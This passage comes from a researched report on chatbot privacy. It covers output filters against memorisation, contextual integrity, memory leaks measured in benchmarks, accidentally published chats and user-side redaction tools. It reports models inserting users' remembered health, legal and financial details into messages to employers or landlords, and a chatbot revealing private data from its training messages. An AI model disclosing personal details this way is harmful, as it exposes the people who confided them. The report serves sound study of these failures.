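A match also does not prove infringement. The code may have a licence that permits reuse, the text may be old enough to be in the public domain, or two programmers may have written the same routine because there are few sensible ways to write it. Copilot's reference can also point to the wrong owner. If someone copied a file into their own repository and attached a permissive licence they had no right to grant, the link and licence name would wrongly suggest that reuse was allowed. The absence of a match does not rule out infringement, because the search leaves out so much.

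### Whether a filter only hides memorisation

Critics object that output filters hide what a model has memorised without removing it. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter called MemFree to test how much protection even a perfect filter would give. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens on a stored list from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

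The output can never contain a run on the list, but it can still contain nine copied tokens, one changed token and nine more copied ones. The researchers found that models did produce close copies that differed only in spelling, punctuation or a synonym. They also found that the version of Copilot available in 2022, with blocking switched on, still produced well-known code when the names or the layout differed from the original. GitHub may have improved the filter since then, but its documentation still describes a search for matching code.

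The objection is strongest for short, sensitive facts. A telephone number written with spaces instead of hyphens is a different string but just as useful to a stalker. A filter is also separate from the model, so it protects nobody when the developer publishes the weights and other people run the model without it. It can also mislead people investigating what a model has memorized. An author who asks a chatbot for pages of her novel and gets nothing may conclude that the model doesn't contain the novel, when the filter blocked the pages.

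Defenders of filters can reply that a stored telephone number harms its owner only when somebody sees it. The MemFree filter made outputs much less similar to the training text at every model size tested, and the researchers call defences against exact copying "necessary but not sufficient". Developers can remove duplicates or use differential privacy only when they train a model, so a filter may be the only protection immediately available for a model already in use.

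The reply works when the harm comes from disclosure through a company's own service, but not when the complaint concerns the model's weights, as in the Munich case against OpenAI. It also depends on how often near copies get through in ordinary use, which MemFree's tests on training passages can't measure. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by keeping a private record of what their filters block and letting independent auditors examine it. If the count rose, auditors could tell that a new model had memorised more, even if its users never saw a copied line.

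## Giving users control over personal data

A filter that compares output with training data cannot catch personal details that users typed in, or facts that a model infers about them. Chatbots have settings that limit some of these leaks, but many people miss these settings or misunderstand what they do.

### Five routes

| Route | Example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | A model recites a home address from a web page | The model |
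| Inference | A model works out where a user lives from remarks about local holidays | The model |
| Text the user enters | An employee pastes in a complaint with the customer's account number | The interface that accepts it and the system that keeps it |
| Stored memory | A chatbot mentions a user's illness in an email to their manager | The system that supplies the memory and the model that repeats it |
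| Shared pages | A user publishes a chat that they meant to keep private | The interface |

Language models can reproduce memorised text word for word, as they do with books, but they can also infer personal details they have never stored. Suppose a user writes that she has Tuesday off for a horse race and will take the tram to the beach. She probably lives in Melbourne, and deleting her name from the message would not hide that. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao et al., 2026) cites research in which language models inferred sensitive attributes from innocuous text with up to 85 percent accuracy, about 240 times faster than people could. The models did this even when the writers had tried to anonymise their text.

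Text that a user enters reaches strangers only if something else goes wrong, such as a security breach, a model memorising the text in later training, or a fault like the one in ChatGPT's cache in March 2023. The interface affects how much personal data such a failure can expose, because a box that accepts a whole document makes it easy to paste in details the task doesn't need.

To give a model memory, software usually extracts statements about the user from earlier conversations, saves them as text and adds them to the system prompt of later ones, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. The model then receives "The user takes medication for depression" alongside a request for a recipe or a letter, and has to leave out this unneeded detail. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), developers who train a model further to be helpful can accidentally make it start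 volunteering sensitive memories where they don't belong.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a disclosure means asking who is sending the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender got it. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness to get treatment, so the doctor may pass the details to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

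Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the side effects of a new antidepressant. Three months later she asks it to write to her manager to postpone a deadline, and the draft says that she is still adjusting to her medication. The draft breaks the norms under which she gave the information, because she mentioned the drug only to get medical advice and the recipient is now her employer. The same sentence might have been necessary in an email to the company's occupational health service about shorter hours.

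Simpler rules each get one of these emails wrong. A ban on repeating health information would spoil the letter to occupational health, and a rule that she gave up her privacy by telling the chatbot would allow that information in the letter to her manager. But contextual integrity doesn't settle every case. Some people would like their manager to know, and the model can't tell without asking. The norms for chatbots are also unsettled, because people use chatbots as doctors, diaries and search engines. Kwesi and colleagues report that many users believe health privacy law protects their chats, although most chatbots fall outside it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and others, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgments more than the trustworthiness of the recipient did.

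The woman can still delete the sentence before she sends the email. An interface could help by highlighting everything in the draft that came from the assistant's memory, unless she had let the assistant send emails without showing them to her.

### Remembered details in the wrong message

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) measured how often models make this kind of mistake. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 personal details, and had models write messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords, loan officers and HR departments. On average, a message needed about 7 details, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. The researchers didn't score the rest because it was debatable whether to share them.

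Each model wrote every message five times. The researchers counted a detail as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong:

| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column for GPT-5 means that about 37 of a person's 147 details reached the wrong recipient at some point in roughly 230 messages, not that a quarter of the messages leaked something. When GPT-5 wrote only one version of each message, the figure was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent, or about 14 details, after 40, so a user who tried the chatbot once or twice would probably see no problem.

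Some leaks were serious. One message gave a personnel department the case number of a divorce, and another told a landlord that a nurse's licence had been suspended. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail, such as financial details that a financial aid office didn't need. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only what was strictly required, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen3 model reason before it answered reduced leaks with almost no loss of needed information, which suggests that better models could make fewer of these mistakes.

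The test has weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-5, one of the models under test, to decide which details were appropriate, though they kept only clear-cut cases. They also instructed the models to take the memories into account, which may have led them to use too many. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models on a related failure, in which an irrelevant memory affects a reply. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53 percent, but the researchers had searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong. GPT-5.2 failed in only 4 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. However, in a separate set of cases where memories were helpful, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of them 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

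Engineers can also filter memories before the model sees them. In the same study, a strict filter that passed on only memories similar to the user's question cut the average rate of irrelevant intrusions from 50 percent to zero. But it also raised how often the model failed to use helpful memories from 20 to 97 percent, which removed almost all the benefit of having memory. Using a second model to choose the memories had smaller effects. Intrusions fell to 31 percent, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19 to 27 percent.

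### Chats that people published by mistake

In late April 2025, Meta released a separate app for its chatbot with a Discover feed, where anyone could read conversations that other users had posted. In June, a security researcher found home addresses and information about court cases in the feed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). The technology site Thurrott also mentions medical records, tax records and confessions of affairs.

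People published these chats through a Share button. Some seemed to think that it saved a chat privately, as Android Authority reported in *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). In many other apps, a Share button lets the user choose a recipient. Meta said that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to post it. Users did press the button, but those who thought they were saving a chat had not chosen to publish it. The reports don't establish how many posts were mistakes. Their evidence for mistakes is the content of the posts, since few people would knowingly publish their address beside a legal problem.

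Later in June, Meta added a warning that posts were public and that users should leave out personal information. In early July the Mozilla Foundation, in *Meta* (2025), was still asking for clearer icons and stronger friction, and more than 10,000 people had signed its petition. A stronger step would be to show users a preview of their post as a stranger would see it, with their name and picture.

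For a time in 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable". Smaller text explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. At the end of July, journalists found thousands of shared chats through Google, including some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI withdrew the option around 1 August and began working with search engines to remove the pages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, called the feature a short-lived experiment and said it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

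Users had ticked the box themselves, so the software worked as designed. Some may have missed the smaller text, or thought that only people with the link could find the chat. The pages didn't display the user's account name, but a conversation about someone's job, town and divorce can still identify them. Under contextual integrity, sending a link to one friend and listing a page on Google are very different disclosures, yet users could go from one to the other by ticking a single box. The risk was already known. In 2023, private conversations with Google's chatbot Bard had appeared in search results because of its sharing feature, as Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) recall in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*.

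The interface caused both exposures, so the companies could fix them without retraining a model. Withdrawing an option prevents new mistakes, but it doesn't retrieve copies that other people have already saved.

### Whether people find the settings

Three common settings limit what a chatbot company keeps or uses. A memory switch lets users stop the chatbot from carrying details from one conversation to the next. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and, in ChatGPT, out of the chatbot's memory. With a training opt-out, users tell the company not to use their conversations to train its models.

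*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in the summer of 2024. Most did not know that companies could train models on their data or that users could opt out. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), only three students mentioned having used temporary chats before the study, and only two had opted out of training.

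Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT, without mentioning privacy to them. The tasks, such as sorting emails and searching a housing contract, involved invented names, addresses and social security numbers. None of the students looked for the memory or training settings, though both were in the usual menu.

In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. It let them remove or disguise the details and showed the two settings, one for training and one for memory. Eight students noticed the settings and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory. Another said "I would opt out of this" but left training on after reading the description, which matched ChatGPT's own.

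The panel also gave some students a reason to stop checking for personal details themselves. The researchers had deliberately made it ignore details such as bank account numbers. Four students noticed such details or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing about it. Another student stopped using the panel to disguise details after switching off training and memory. The study had only ten participants, so it can't show how common these reactions are.

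The memory switch confused both students who used it. One wondered whether the chatbot would forget earlier messages in the same conversation. It did in this copy of ChatGPT, though not in the real product, so the experiment caused part of the confusion. But people also misunderstand the real feature. Some interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasted for only one conversation. Someone who believes this might open a new chat to leave a painful subject behind, then find that the chatbot brings it up again.

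Users can easily misjudge what a chatbot has saved, because it usually saves information without being told to. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21 percent contained health information, a broad category that included diet and sleep. More than 95 percent of the memories ChatGPT had saved did not follow a request to remember something. The researchers searched only the message just before each memory for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed a few requests, but probably not enough to change this finding. Some memories go beyond facts, such as one in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) that records a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

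The memory feature is meant to save details without being asked, and a user who has left it on may be glad not to repeat a nut allergy in every chat. A chatbot could save details like this automatically and ask before it saves a diagnosis.

### Which controls people value

Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support to rate nine controls. Each person read descriptions of four of them and said how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot and their sense of protection. The table shows the odds of a higher rating, compared with the option to delete a conversation:

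| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Sense of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anonymous chat, which stays out of the history | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A figure below 1 means that people rated the control lower than deletion, not that the control discouraged them. The difference in willingness between deletion and anonymous chat could be due to chance.

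People gave low ratings to controls they didn't understand. One participant thought that on-device processing meant continuing a chat on another device, when it means that the text never leaves the device. The training opt-out made some people aware of a danger they had never considered, and many doubted that it would work. About one in six participants thought that no control could really protect them. Thirty-five people feared that, with a sharing control, a wrong click or a fault would make their conversations public, which was a reasonable fear after the Discover feed.

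These ratings measure how reassuring people found each control, and a reassuring control may not protect a user best. Deleting a chat hides it from a partner who picks up the phone, a danger many participants had in mind, but it does not remove the chat from a model that has already trained on it. Opting out early could have prevented that training.

### Removing details before sending

Users who don't trust a company's settings can keep details from reaching it in the first place. Half of the regular users in the UK survey said they already edited sensitive information out of their messages. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, built a browser extension that helps with this. It works in four steps:

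1. When the user stops typing, a language model looks for personal details and highlights them.
2. The user chooses which to change. Rescriber can replace a name with a placeholder such as "NAME1", or make a detail vaguer, so that a street address becomes "near Central Park".
3. ChatGPT receives only the edited message.
4. Rescriber puts the original names back into the reply on the user's screen.

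Zhou and colleagues built one version with Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, and one with GPT-4o. In a test on 240 texts, about 94 percent of what each version flagged was personal information. The GPT-4o version found 88 percent of the personal details and the Llama version 63 percent. Presidio, a conventional detection program from Microsoft, found 68 percent but raised many more false alarms. The GPT-4o version sends OpenAI the unedited message, including the details the tool is meant to hide from the company. The researchers included it mainly for comparison.

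Twelve ChatGPT users, all somewhat concerned about privacy, tried both versions on a prepared task and on a message of their own. They were satisfied with ChatGPT's reply in 84 percent of attempts. In those attempts they changed an average of 30 details in a table of travel data, but only 1.3 in their own messages. Many had avoided bringing their most personal messages to a recorded session, so the 1.3 average may be too low.

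Hiding details usually did little harm to the replies. GPT-4o compared replies to the original and edited messages on a scale where 3 meant equal quality and lower scores favoured the reply to the original. Most averages were between 2.7 and 3.1, but the content of the replies about the travel table scored 2.4, probably because so many placeholders made the table hard to interpret. The comparison left out attempts that had disappointed the user, so it may understate the harm.

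The participants' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, although the Llama version missed about three times as many details in the earlier test. Twelve people are too few to rule out a difference, but users are also unlikely to notice what a detector misses. One participant said they didn't know whether the tool had caught everything. A tool like Rescriber can therefore create false confidence, much as the students' panel did. It also protects less against inference, because a remark like the one about the horse race contains no name or number to flag.

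### Data already in a model's weights

All these controls act on text before a company trains on it, or on copies stored outside the model. Training spreads a conversation's influence across billions of weights, so it can't be deleted like a stored record. A user who opts out today may keep future chats out of training, but opting out doesn't remove the influence of earlier chats from models already trained on them.

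The company can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or filter the output, which leaves the data in the model. It can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model forget specific information. Zhou and colleagues note that models can still recall details closely related to what they were supposed to forget.

Settings also give no control to people who don't use the product. Users of Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, said it revealed addresses and bank details from the private KakaoTalk messages in its training data. The people who wrote those messages may never have opened Lee Luda, in which case a privacy menu inside it could not have helped them. The same is true of a customer whose complaint an employee pastes into a chatbot. A student in the study by Nezhad and colleagues admitted to being more careful with their own contact details than with someone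 else's, and said this was "not good".
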